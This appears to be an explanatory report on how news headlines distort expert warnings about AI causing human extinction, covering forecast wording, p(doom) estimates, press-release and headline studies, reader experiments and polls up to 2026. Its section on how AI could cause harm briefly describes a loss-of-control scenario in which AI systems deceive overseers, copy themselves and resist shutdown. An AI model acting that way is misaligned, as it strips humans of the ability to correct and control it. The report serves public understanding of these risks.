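# Judging headlines about AI and human extinction against other catastrophic risks

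## What headlines about AI and human extinction are claiming

For more than a decade, scientists and technology executives have warned that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction, and news organisations have reported those warnings in headlines. Some of the warnings are forecasts that give a percentage and a deadline. Others call for caution without giving either, but the headlines for both kinds can look much the same.

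A typical example is Quiroz-Gutierrez's *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (2026), which the American business magazine Fortune published that May. The rest of the headline mentions the machines' own "preservation goals" and ends with "within 10 years".

A full claim about a future disaster has five parts: a speaker, an event, a probability, a horizon (the date by which the event must happen to count) and a condition (what must happen first). Fortune's headline has an event, extinction, and a horizon, ten years, but no probability or condition. Its only label for the speaker is "AI godfather", which here means Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal known for foundational work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI. Journalists also use the nickname for Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field.

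The condition is in the article, where Bengio's warning begins "If we build machines that are way smarter than us". The time horizon is less certain than it looked. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports Bengio's view that major risks from AI could start to appear in five to ten years, or possibly sooner. That is when the danger could begin, but a reader of the headline could easily take it for the date by which everyone is dead. The article's only percentage comes from Bengio's argument that extinction would be so bad that even a 1% chance of it is unacceptable. This is a view about how much risk to tolerate, not an estimate of how likely extinction is.

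The condition is the easiest of the five parts to lose, and it can change the number a great deal. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* quotes Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals match what people intend. Christiano expects that if people build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) without more robust alignment, they will permanently lose control of it. If that happens, he adds, "most people could die". He expects the loss of control if the first condition is met, but says only that the deaths could follow if the second is met too.

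A conditional estimate has to be multiplied by the chance that its condition comes true to give a plain forecast. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 40% chance that some company builds superintelligence without adequate safeguards by 2040 and, if that happens, a 25% chance that everyone dies by that date. The forecast for extinction by this route is 0.4 × 0.25, or 10%. An editor who prints "25% chance" without the "if" reports a risk two and a half times as high as the researcher's forecast.

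### Extinction, catastrophe and takeover

The event needs as much care as the number, because four different outcomes share the same alarming vocabulary.

Extinction is the death of all humans. Forecasters sometimes loosen this definition slightly so that they can settle a question. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a 2022 exercise with 169 experts and forecasters, counted any fall in the population below 5,000 as extinction. A global catastrophe kills more than 10% of the world's population, which today means more than 800 million people. Most forecasting studies also require the deaths to occur within five years. The Black Death, which may have killed a third of Europe and about a tenth of everyone then alive, came close to that 10% threshold, and humanity recovered.

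An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects that leaves survivors. Headlines leave out the second possibility. In 2026, The Next Web reported Bengio's warning under the headline *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct*, and the summary beneath it used "existential threat" as if it meant the same thing. An AI takeover is a lasting loss of human control to AI systems, which people might or might not survive.

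The outcomes overlap, but each can happen without at least one of the others, as some invented cases show.

| Imagined outcome | Extinction | Global catastrophe | Existential catastrophe | AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pandemic kills 15% of people in two years and societies recover | No | Yes | No | No |
| Terrorists use AI to design a pathogen that kills everyone within a year | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
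| AI systems seize lasting control of governments and armies but leave people alive | No | No | Yes, if humanity's prospects are gone for good | Yes |
| A human dictatorship uses AI surveillance to rule the world forever, without mass killing | No | No | Yes | No |
| Births stop, and the last people die of old age a century later | Yes | No | Yes | No |

People disagree about the takeover row. Many researchers would count any permanent loss of control as an existential catastrophe, even if the survivors lived comfortably. Others can imagine people doing well under AI rulers. Nobody can therefore convert a percentage for "takeover" into a percentage for deaths without asking the person who gave it.

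### What the percentages mean

AI researchers often skip these distinctions and talk about p(doom), a person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes disaster. The term began as shorthand among AI researchers and on internet forums devoted to rational thinking, and it reached a wider public in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. It is written like a mathematical formula, which makes it look more exact than it is. As Scribner explains in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some people mean literal extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Often they also don't say by what date.

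The published figures vary widely. Scribner lists 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, about 20% from Elon Musk, 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and 10% to 20% from Hinton. Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic, gives no number but considers doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". These estimates don't necessarily refer to the same outcome. Axios describes Amodei's 25% as the chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include outcomes well short of extinction. It attaches Hinton's range to human extinction, but in an interview reported by Fortune, Hinton described the danger as AI taking control of people.

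One speaker on one occasion can produce two very different headlines. In 2023 Christiano told a podcast that there was something like a 10% to 20% chance of an AI takeover that ends with many or most humans dead. He also put the chance of "doom" shortly after AI reaches human level at perhaps 50/50. The lower figure appeared in the headline of Bove's *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'* (2023), and the higher one in the headline of TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?*. The figures differ because "doom" covered more outcomes, and because its period began when AI reached human level rather than on a calendar date.

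When a forecast has a date, its percentage is normally a cumulative probability, the chance that the event happens at least once by that date. "10% within a decade" means 10% over the whole ten years, not 10% each year. A cumulative probability can't fall as the date moves later, so anyone who gives 10% by 2036 must give at least 10% by 2100. Two experts who give 10% and 30% may not disagree if the first was thinking of the next decade and the second of the century.

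Reports on groups of experts usually give the median, which is the middle answer when the answers are sorted by size. If five people answer 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 90%, the median is 2%, but the average is about 21%, mostly because of the person who answered 90%. When opinions are as far apart as Yampolskiy's and LeCun's, the choice between median and average can determine whether a survey sounds frightening.

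Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often things happen. If a weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on a hundred days, it should rain on about ten of them. Nobody can check an extinction forecast this way, since there is no run of past cases and no one would survive to score a forecast that came true. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess". The numbers are still informative, because a person who says 15% is plainly more worried than one who says 0.1%, and may have good reasons. But the figure is a degree of belief, and Axios notes that inside a laboratory a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Readers can be well or badly calibrated too, depending on whether they believe a claim as strongly as the evidence supports.

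### How AI could do such harm

Headlines rarely have room to explain how AI could cause human extinction, and many readers imagine a scenario from films. The people who issue the warnings mostly mean one of three things.

The first is misuse. AI could make it much easier for a small group to design biological or chemical weapons, or to cripple a country's critical infrastructure. This doesn't require an AI with goals of its own. Misuse is more likely to cause a global catastrophe than extinction, because killing everyone would require reaching every isolated population on Earth.

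The second is loss of control, in which an autonomous AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend, deceives the people who oversee it, copies itself to other computers and resists being shut down. Takeover forecasts are mostly about this scenario. Scribner cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's finding that today's systems are not capable of it. They would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding what they do and gaining access to systems in the real world. He also points to recent cases in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, acted maliciously, so the difference between today's systems and ones capable of this scenario is a matter of degree.

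The third concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build a better AI, which then helps build one better still. This is a concern because it could leave people less time to notice and fix a problem, and could turn today's limited systems into superintelligence sooner than regulators or the companies themselves expect, not because it is a separate cause of extinction. Much of the disagreement over dates is about how fast this loop will run.

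### From Hawking's interview to September 2026

Self-improvement was already central to the argument in December 2014, when the physicist Stephen Hawking spoke to the BBC. Asked about an upgrade to the system he used to communicate, Hawking said that the primitive AI of the day had proved very useful, but that "full artificial intelligence", a machine able to match or surpass people, could end the human race. He said such a machine would redesign itself at an ever increasing rate, and humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete.

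Hawking gave no probability or date. The news stories included his condition that the AI be "full", but the headlines left it out. The BBC's was *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, and the headline of Associated Press' *Hawking* (2014) was similar. The BBC also printed a dissenting view from Rollo Carpenter, creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who expected full AI within a few decades but thought people would stay in charge of the technology for "a decently long time".

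A warning that gives no date can be reported as news at any time. Snopes recorded that the New York Post ran Hawking's remark as a story again on 1 May 2023, five years after his death.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the warning that did most to put AI beside the older threats. Its many signatories included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leader of Meta. The one-sentence statement, reproduced in the organisation's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", and named pandemics and nuclear war as risks of the same societal scale.

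The statement that the scientists signed contained no probability and no date. The signatories endorsed a ranking of priorities, and a person can hold that AI deserves as much attention as nuclear war while thinking it far less likely to kill anyone in the next ten years. Priority also depends on how bad the outcome would be, how much others are already doing and whether more effort would help. The shift from priority to the size of the risk began with the Center for AI Safety's own press release, which was headed "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". Engadget's headline, *AI presents 'risk of extinction' on par with nuclear war*, made nearly the same comparison, but neither "on scale with" nor "on par with" appears in the statement.

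Press attention did not lead to lasting public curiosity. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) judged that the statement had captured public and media attention more successfully than any other effort of its kind, but found that online searches for "AI extinction" had stayed extremely low.

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a public post that accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Axios counted more than 110 million views of the post within days. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed Coxon and gave a probability and a time frame, which Hawking and the 2023 signatories had not done. The headline of Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (2026) continued with "within next decade", but the headline of CBS News' *Anthropic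 researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) left out the time frame. Neither headline included Hubinger's qualification, which Fox Business reported in the body of its story, that the risk from present models is low and that his worry is superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement.

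## How these headlines are produced

A claim about extinction usually passes through several people before it becomes a headline. It starts in a researcher's post, paper or book, in an open letter, or in a survey. A press officer summarises it in a press release, a reporter turns the release into a story, and an editor often writes the headline. News apps, other outlets and readers then pass the headline on, often with little of the story.

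A survey result can lose important details before it becomes a headline. Suppose AI researchers answer a survey question about what would follow if machines outperformed people at every task, and their median answer is a 5% chance, by 2100, of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. The press officer leaves out the condition and writes that experts see a 5% chance of extinction or loss of control. The reporter opens with extinction and doesn't mention 2100 until the seventh paragraph. The editor, who has room for about ten words, writes "AI could wipe out humanity, experts warn". Nobody has made anything up, but the headline omits the condition, the date, the probability and the possibility of losing control without going extinct.

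Some claims reach the public without these steps, as Coxon's resignation post did on X. Axios described an online panic among millions who had not known that AI researchers routinely calculate the odds of extinction. A direct post keeps the author's wording, but many people who see it don't know how researchers use these estimates.

### Press releases

Overstatement can begin with the source. Human-IST's *AI going rogue?* (2026) summarises a review by Jascha Bareis and colleagues of 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. The reviewers found bold claims, often with little to support them, and speculative calculations of when a catastrophe would become unstoppable.

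The best evidence on how press offices exaggerate research comes from health science. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011 with the research papers behind them and the 668 news stories that followed. A release counted as exaggerated if it gave more direct advice than the paper, presented a correlation as a cause, or applied a result from animals to people. For example, if a paper reported only that wine drinkers had more cancer, a release that said wine increases the risk of cancer was exaggerated. Between 33% and 40% of releases were exaggerated, depending on the kind of exaggeration.

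*The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) repeated the work with 348 press releases from 2014 and 2015. The table shows the share of news stories that exaggerated when the press release had exaggerated and when it had not.

| Kind of exaggeration | 2011, exaggerated release | 2011, accurate release | 2014–15, exaggerated release | 2014–15, accurate release |
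|---|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice | 58% | 17% | 49% | 60% |
| Correlation presented as cause | 81% | 18% | 82% | 16% |
| Animal result applied to people | 86% | 10% | 72% | 9% |

The two samples agree closely on claims about causes and animal research. Reporters usually exaggerated when the press release did and seldom when it didn't. The result for advice did not replicate, perhaps because the coding was crude, since a sensible warning not to eat too much chocolate counted as exaggeration if the paper hadn't included it. Both studies are observational, so they can't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news. A paper that overstated its findings could have misled the press officer and the reporter separately.

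The evidence that stronger claims get press releases more coverage is weak. In the 2011 sample, 57% of the releases with exaggerated causal claims led to at least one news story, against 50% of the others, a gap that could easily be chance. In the later sample, the figures were 57% and 56%. In a Dutch replication that Bratton and colleagues describe, however, exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to make the news. Caveats don't seem to put journalists off. In the 2011 sample, 69% of releases with a caveat about a causal claim got coverage, against 51% of those without one, although few releases had any caveats.

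Sumner and colleagues put most of the responsibility on scientists, who approve most university releases before they go out. The habit can change, as Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) found fewer overstated causal claims after this line of research began, in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*.

Extinction claims are harder to check in this way, because an open letter or an employee's post has no peer-reviewed paper behind it. But the heading of the Center for AI Safety's 2023 press release also went further than the statement itself.

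### Stories and headlines

Reporters have to write more in less time than they used to, and many who cover AI are not specialists. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, an essay critical of extinction warnings, quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who thinks shallow or sensational technology stories take fewer resources to produce and often attract more readers. News stories also put their main claim in the first sentence or two, and the headline writer works mostly from those sentences. Conditions and dates tend to come later.

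The most detailed evidence on headlines comes from Upworthy, an American website known for clickbait. Its editors commonly drafted 25 headlines for a story, showed the most promising ones to visitors at random and counted the clicks. In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) analysed 12,448 of these experiments from 2013 to 2015, covering more than 53,000 headlines. All the headlines in an experiment led to the same story, so the difference in clicks is explained by the wording rather than the subject.

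Each negative word, such as "wrong" or "awful", raised the click rate of an average-length headline by 2.3% in relative terms. The average headline got a click 1.39% of the time, so one more negative word would bring in about three more clicks per 10,000 displays. This is a small effect, though an outlet with millions of visitors might care about it. Words that express fear slightly reduced clicks, which the researchers had not expected. This matters for headlines about extinction because most of their negative words are presumably frightening.

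Later work supports the Upworthy result but not the broader idea that negative headlines always get more clicks. Reiss and Roggenkamp (2025), in *A Comment on "Negativity Drives Online News Consumption"*, used two large language models to judge each headline's meaning instead of counting words. They still found that negative headlines got more clicks, but no longer found that positive ones got fewer. Upworthy was only one site, however, and *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online* covers more than 150,000 headline tests on 398 news platforms worldwide. In those tests, negative wording made no difference on average, and its effect varied greatly between platforms.

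Follow-up experiments suggested that people who wanted credible information took negative wording as a sign of manipulation and engaged less, even on important subjects, while the same wording could appeal to people reading for enjoyment. A serious newspaper could therefore lose readers with a headline that would have done well at Upworthy.

A frightening subject may matter more than frightening words. Freethink reports that a Guardian article on AI's worst-case scenarios had five times as many readers as one on the best cases, and that an essay about "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the Financial Times website the day it appeared. A critic of this kind of coverage chose these examples, so they don't show how the average extinction story performs.

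### Sharing

A social media post usually carries only the headline and a sentence or two, leaving out any qualifications in the body of the story. Whether people share a story depends partly on how negative it is. Watson, van der Linden and colleagues (2024), in *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media*, matched 95,282 articles from the Daily Mail, the Guardian, the New York Times and the New York Post with posts on Facebook and Twitter. After allowing for other features of the articles, they found that users shared links to negative ones 1.91 times as much. The effect was much stronger on Facebook than on Twitter. The researchers suggest that journalists who see their negative stories spread may write more of them.

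*Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement* (Talaga, Batorski and Wojcieszak, 2025) reports a different result, based on 6.1 million Facebook posts by 97 news organisations in six countries. Negative posts received about 15% fewer reactions and 13% fewer comments than other posts, with no clear overall difference in shares. Watson and colleagues counted links that users chose to post, whereas Talaga and colleagues counted responses to the outlets' own posts. Perhaps people pass on an alarming article as a warning but are less inclined to press "like" when a newspaper posts one. Neither study looked at AI stories separately.

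### How much AI news is about extinction

The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* criticises journalists for often building up hype about AI. It also reports that computer scientists complain in private about relentlessly negative stories on "killer robots", and it acknowledges that such stories exist.

Counts of articles do not support the complaint. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI from January 2022 to October 2024. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to find the 16,312 that reported a harm or risk, which came from 27 countries. Existential risks appeared in 7.24% of these, even though the category included loss of control as well as extinction. Societal risks, such as job losses and political deception, appeared in 50.6%,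 and legal and rights-related risks in 32.9%. Existential risks appeared in less than 3% of all the AI articles collected.

The share was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at about 9% of the articles on harms, and lowest in Africa. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk more often than left-leaning ones, 9.1% against 6.8%. These figures are approximate. In a test sample, GPT-4o put about 15% of the harms in plainly wrong categories, a high error rate when existential risk makes up only 7% of the total. The researchers also couldn't retrieve most of the articles they had identified, many because of paywalls.

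A six-country study by the same three researchers is compatible with this, though it may not appear so at first. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) found that 20% of American articles on AI's harms fell under "AI system safety, failures and limitations". That category includes extinction, but also chatbots with weak safeguards and systems that don't work well, so the 20% is not the share of coverage about extinction. Left-leaning American outlets wrote mainly about these everyday failures, while right-leaning ones concentrated on mass harm and extinction.

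The same care is needed with a British study that Freethink cites to show that frightening AI stories far outnumber hopeful ones. Roe and Perkins (2023), in *'What they're not telling you about ChatGPT'*, sorted 671 headlines from January to May 2023 by theme. They put 37% under "impending danger" and 13% under the positive capabilities of AI. They did not count headlines about extinction separately. Their examples of impending danger include one quoting Elon Musk on "annihilation" and another about AI putting a quarter of jobs at risk. They also stopped collecting on 30 May, the day the Center for AI Safety published its statement, so they missed most of the headlines that followed it.

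A headline can also sound anxious without mentioning any disaster. In *An Alien in the Newsroom*, Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024) built an index of "AI anxiety" and applied it to 1,682 headlines that ten European and American newspapers published in the six months before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The index combines nine features. A headline scores higher if AI is its subject, if the verb describes something a person would do, if it is about an uncertain future, or if it names few real people and places. Mentions of dangers such as an AI uprising are only one part of the score.

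After ChatGPT's release, the anxiety index rose by 10.59% overall, with a 61.41% rise in regional newspapers and a 6.82% fall in national ones. Scores also tended to rise at papers that suddenly covered AI much more, and Sanguinetti and Palomo think those newsrooms lacked expertise. Negative headlines became more common, but positive ones outnumbered them throughout.

Journalists often compare AI with older threats. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study by João Magalhães and Rik Smit of AI coverage in the New York Times, the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo between June 2020 and September 2023. Comparisons with nuclear weapons or the effects of climate change were common in all three. Magalhães and Smit see these comparisons as part of a drama in which AI's arrival is inevitable but its outcome is open.

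AI as a whole gets far more news coverage than climate change. Simon's *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0* found AI in about 10% of stories from more than 1,600 English-language outlets between January 2025 and June 2026, and climate change in about 2%. If existential risk still made up less than 3% of AI articles, it would have appeared in less than about 0.3% of all stories. This estimate is rough because it combines two samples from different periods.

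These counts all end before September 2026, when the extinction debate became mass news, and the share has probably risen since. They also measure how many articles outlets published, not how many people read them. Existential risk can be a small part of AI coverage and still account for several of the AI stories that people remember.

### Who gains from a frightening headline

Warnings bring outlets more readers, at least sometimes, but money isn't the only reason journalists prefer them. Ryan Heath, then at Axios, told Freethink that congratulating a company on its AI holds nobody to account, and that accountability is one of the main purposes of news.

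Campaigners need public attention to get laws passed. An essay in Freethink argues that reporters quote their warnings without explaining who pays for them. It says that three wealthy donors, Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, made possible hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk from AI. The Future of Life Institute, which lobbies for strict regulation, received more than half a billion dollars from a cryptocurrency donation in 2021. Readers should know about this funding, but it is weak evidence against the warnings, since people who sincerely expected a catastrophe would also spend money to prevent it.

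Critics accuse AI companies of using fear as marketing. A warning that a product might one day overpower humanity also advertises how powerful the product is, and it can make the company that issues it look responsible. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, whose argument Sanguinetti and Palomo discuss, see talk of an AI utopia and talk of an AI apocalypse as closely linked, and argue that both draw attention and money away from the harms that AI developers are causing now. The accusation became widespread in September 2026. Axios reported that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a public relations blunder or deliberate fear marketing, weeks before a public share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion.

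But the same people were worried long before they had anything to sell. Axios notes that leading figures in AI had been saying similar things for years. Some of the best evidence comes from Freethink, which is hostile to the warnings. It quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, an online forum where people have long discussed the dangers of AI. Habryka names Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, as an early contributor, and recalls that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, attended a workshop run by the same community in 2015, seven years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Habryka was boasting about the forum's influence and may have exaggerated it, but the order of events is clear. Others who gave warnings, including Hawking in 2014, had no AI company.

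Some of the warnings also went against the speakers' own interests. Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic. Hubinger, who still worked there, said publicly just before a share sale that the company had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, a statement that could have discouraged investors.

This is strong evidence that the companies did not invent the fear to sell products, though they may still take advantage of it. An executive can believe a warning and still choose to repeat it when it helps the company, and a founder who thinks AI is dangerous can justify building it by arguing that careful people should do so first. A company that wants to avoid regulation or reassure its customers also has a good commercial reason to call extinction science fiction.

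## What readers take from them

Critics of extinction headlines often say the headlines distract people from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses and methods before collecting any data. This makes it harder for researchers to pick a striking result afterwards and present it as the one they were looking for.

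### Experiments with headlines

Each experiment had four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with the opening lines of their stories. One read only about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another only about its immediate harms, and another only about its benefits. The control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would differ in what they read about rather than in tone or political slant.

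The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. All of them came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and nobody took part twice.

In the first experiment, people rated AI's capability, meaning how likely they thought AI was to cause, or be able to cause, a given outcome. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that this question might mix up how likely an outcome is with how bad it would be, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely the outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In the third, they asked all three questions.

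The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed average ratings. The researchers preregistered 69 hypotheses. With so many tests, a few will look significant by luck, so they also corrected their results for this.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Clear after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
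| AI's capability of causing existential harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | Borderline |
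| Impact of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The headlines made people take existential harm slightly more seriously. The average rise was 0.28 on a five-point scale, equivalent to 28 in every 100 people moving up one point while the rest didn't move. This figure can't be converted into a percentage chance of extinction.

If the headlines distracted people from AI's immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. They fell in only one of the seven estimates, and that fall did not reappear in the larger third experiment. In the first experiment, the extinction headlines raised people's ratings of how capable AI is of causing immediate harm. Perhaps any bad news about AI makes people think worse of it in general.

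In the third experiment, participants thought immediate harms were much more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. They also rated the impact of both kinds of harm about the same. Either they were imagining something milder than extinction, or a ten-point scale can't capture the difference between a biased hiring system and the end of humanity.

The experiments measured opinions right after one short reading. They don't show what years of such headlines do, or whether a headline that drops a date or a condition misleads people more than one that keeps it. They also tested individual readers, not governments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, says the result counts against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but that extinction talk could still affect which problems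 get funding, expertise and regulators' attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests that some distraction is possible if the talk is very abstract, concerns only future systems and explicitly plays down current harms.

### Tests of single articles and videos

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce threats to human survival, tested real news items instead of rewritten headlines. In its first study, from December 2022, 500 Americans and Dutch people answered the same questions before and after reading an article or watching a video about the danger of AI. They were split across ten surveys of 50 people each. The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Participants also listed the events they thought most likely to cause extinction, and 40% added AI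 or moved it higher the second time.

The Existential Risk Observatory repeated the test in April 2023 with seven more items and 350 Americans. An essay in Time by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent AI pessimist, raised the average estimate most, by 11 percentage points. Another Time article, co-written by Roman Yampolskiy, raised it by about 4 points. Concern, rated from 0 to 10, rose by 1.5 points after items from The Economist and CNN, but by less than one point after items from Fox News. The Observatory suggests that people respond more to outlets they trust, although the items also differed in length, content and speaker.

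These changes are much larger than those in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, but there are good reasons to discount them. Neither study had a control group. Participants gave an estimate, watched a video about AI killing everyone and then answered the same question again, so they could easily guess what the researchers hoped to find. The measure of awareness also counted people who moved AI up their lists without subtracting those who moved it down, so it would have shown some "increase" even if people had answered at random. Each item had only 50 viewers. A commenter on the first study warned that Prolific's participants are unusually liberal and educated, and the Observatory had not weighted its sample to match the population.

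Neither study followed up with participants later. The first cites earlier research in which about half of such effects lasted, but that research did not measure the effects found here.

The second study also contains a less artificial comparison. Before seeing any news item, 6.9% of participants named AI as a possible cause of extinction in December 2022, and 12.3% did in April 2023. The Observatory calls this growth of 178%, but it is 78%, since the new figure is 178% of the old one. ChatGPT had become famous in the meantime, and the Observatory thinks press coverage may explain the rise.

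### How the wording of a poll changes the majority

Polls are better than experiments at showing what the public as a whole thinks, but their results depend heavily on the question. In April 2023, the polling company YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were, if at all, about the possibility of AI causing "the end of the human race on Earth". Of these, 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, a total of 46%.

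Some people complained that earlier questions in the poll had primed respondents to worry. YouGov therefore ran a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens on 7–11 April, with the questions in a different order and an option to call such an outcome impossible. Again, 46% were concerned, and 10% chose "impossible".

Asking people whether they are "concerned" doesn't show how likely they think extinction is, and changing the order of the items in a poll would not fix this. One person may think the chance is 1% and be very concerned because everyone would die. Another may think it is 20% but not be very concerned because they have decided that nothing can be done. So if 46% of respondents say they are concerned, it doesn't follow that 46% expect extinction.

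Asking people whether extinction is likely is a closer measure of what they expect. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, in a poll of 3,008 registered American voters conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026.

Two polls from September 2026 used other scales. The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for the news organisation Politico on 13–15 September, days after Coxon's resignation. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Sputnik (2026), a Russian state news agency, reports that another 15% saw a small risk and 7% none. On 30 September, Quinnipiac University Poll's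 *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported how many American adults were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival".

| Poll | Answers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Politico, September 2026 | "Almost certain" | 17% |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Extinction from AI is likely | 27% |
| Politico, September 2026 | At least a significant risk | 37% |
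| YouGov, April 2023 | Extinction from AI is at least somewhat likely | 44% |
| YouGov, April 2023 | Very or somewhat concerned about it | 46% |
| Politico, September 2026 | At least a moderate risk | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned about a potential threat to survival | 73% |
| Politico, September 2026 | Any risk at all | 78% |

Some of the spread comes from differences in date and sample. But the four Politico figures come from the same people answering the same question, and an editor could truthfully report that 17%, 37%, 63% or 78% of Americans see a danger. Quinnipiac's 73% is partly due to its cautious wording, since a person can be concerned that something "could potentially" be a threat without expecting it to kill anyone.

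Headline writers then added emotions to the Politico result. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) counted everyone who saw at least a moderate risk as afraid, and Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) went further. The Argument's headline instead treated low priority as a lack of concern. Only 6% of voters in its poll put AI among their two most important issues, and 25% thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. Those voters might care about AI but care more about the cost of living and health care.

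Other polls from that autumn covered AI more broadly, but headlines could easily make them sound like polls on extinction. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, which could mean anything from a hacked bank to a massacre. In October, Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) put the share who held that view at 64%, citing the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. People can hold it because of concerns about their jobs or their children's schools.

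Some changes of wording make little difference. In YouGov's second 2023 poll, support for a six-month pause in some AI development was 57% when the question gave no arguments, 61% when it included a warning from technology leaders, and 60% when it included both that warning and a reply from critics.

### What the September headlines can explain

The high figures of September 2026 may not be due to that month's headlines. The best long comparison is YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, from the same month. The share of American liberals concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

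But three years passed between those two polls, and concern among Americans in general rose and fell during that time. In March 2025, YouGov (2025) found that 37% were concerned about AI causing the end of the human race, fewer than in 2023. By late June it was 43%. In June 2026, Pew Research Center's *Young adults' worry over AI continues to climb* (2026) reported a continuing rise in young people's unease about AI in daily life. These changes happened before the headlines appeared, so the headlines cannot have caused them.

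Quinnipiac asked Americans both before and after the September news whether AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55% expected more harm in March 2026, 11 points more than a year earlier. In September, 53% did. The increase came before the extinction debate became mass news, and the debate didn't add to it. But the question is about daily life, so fear of extinction could have grown without affecting the answers.

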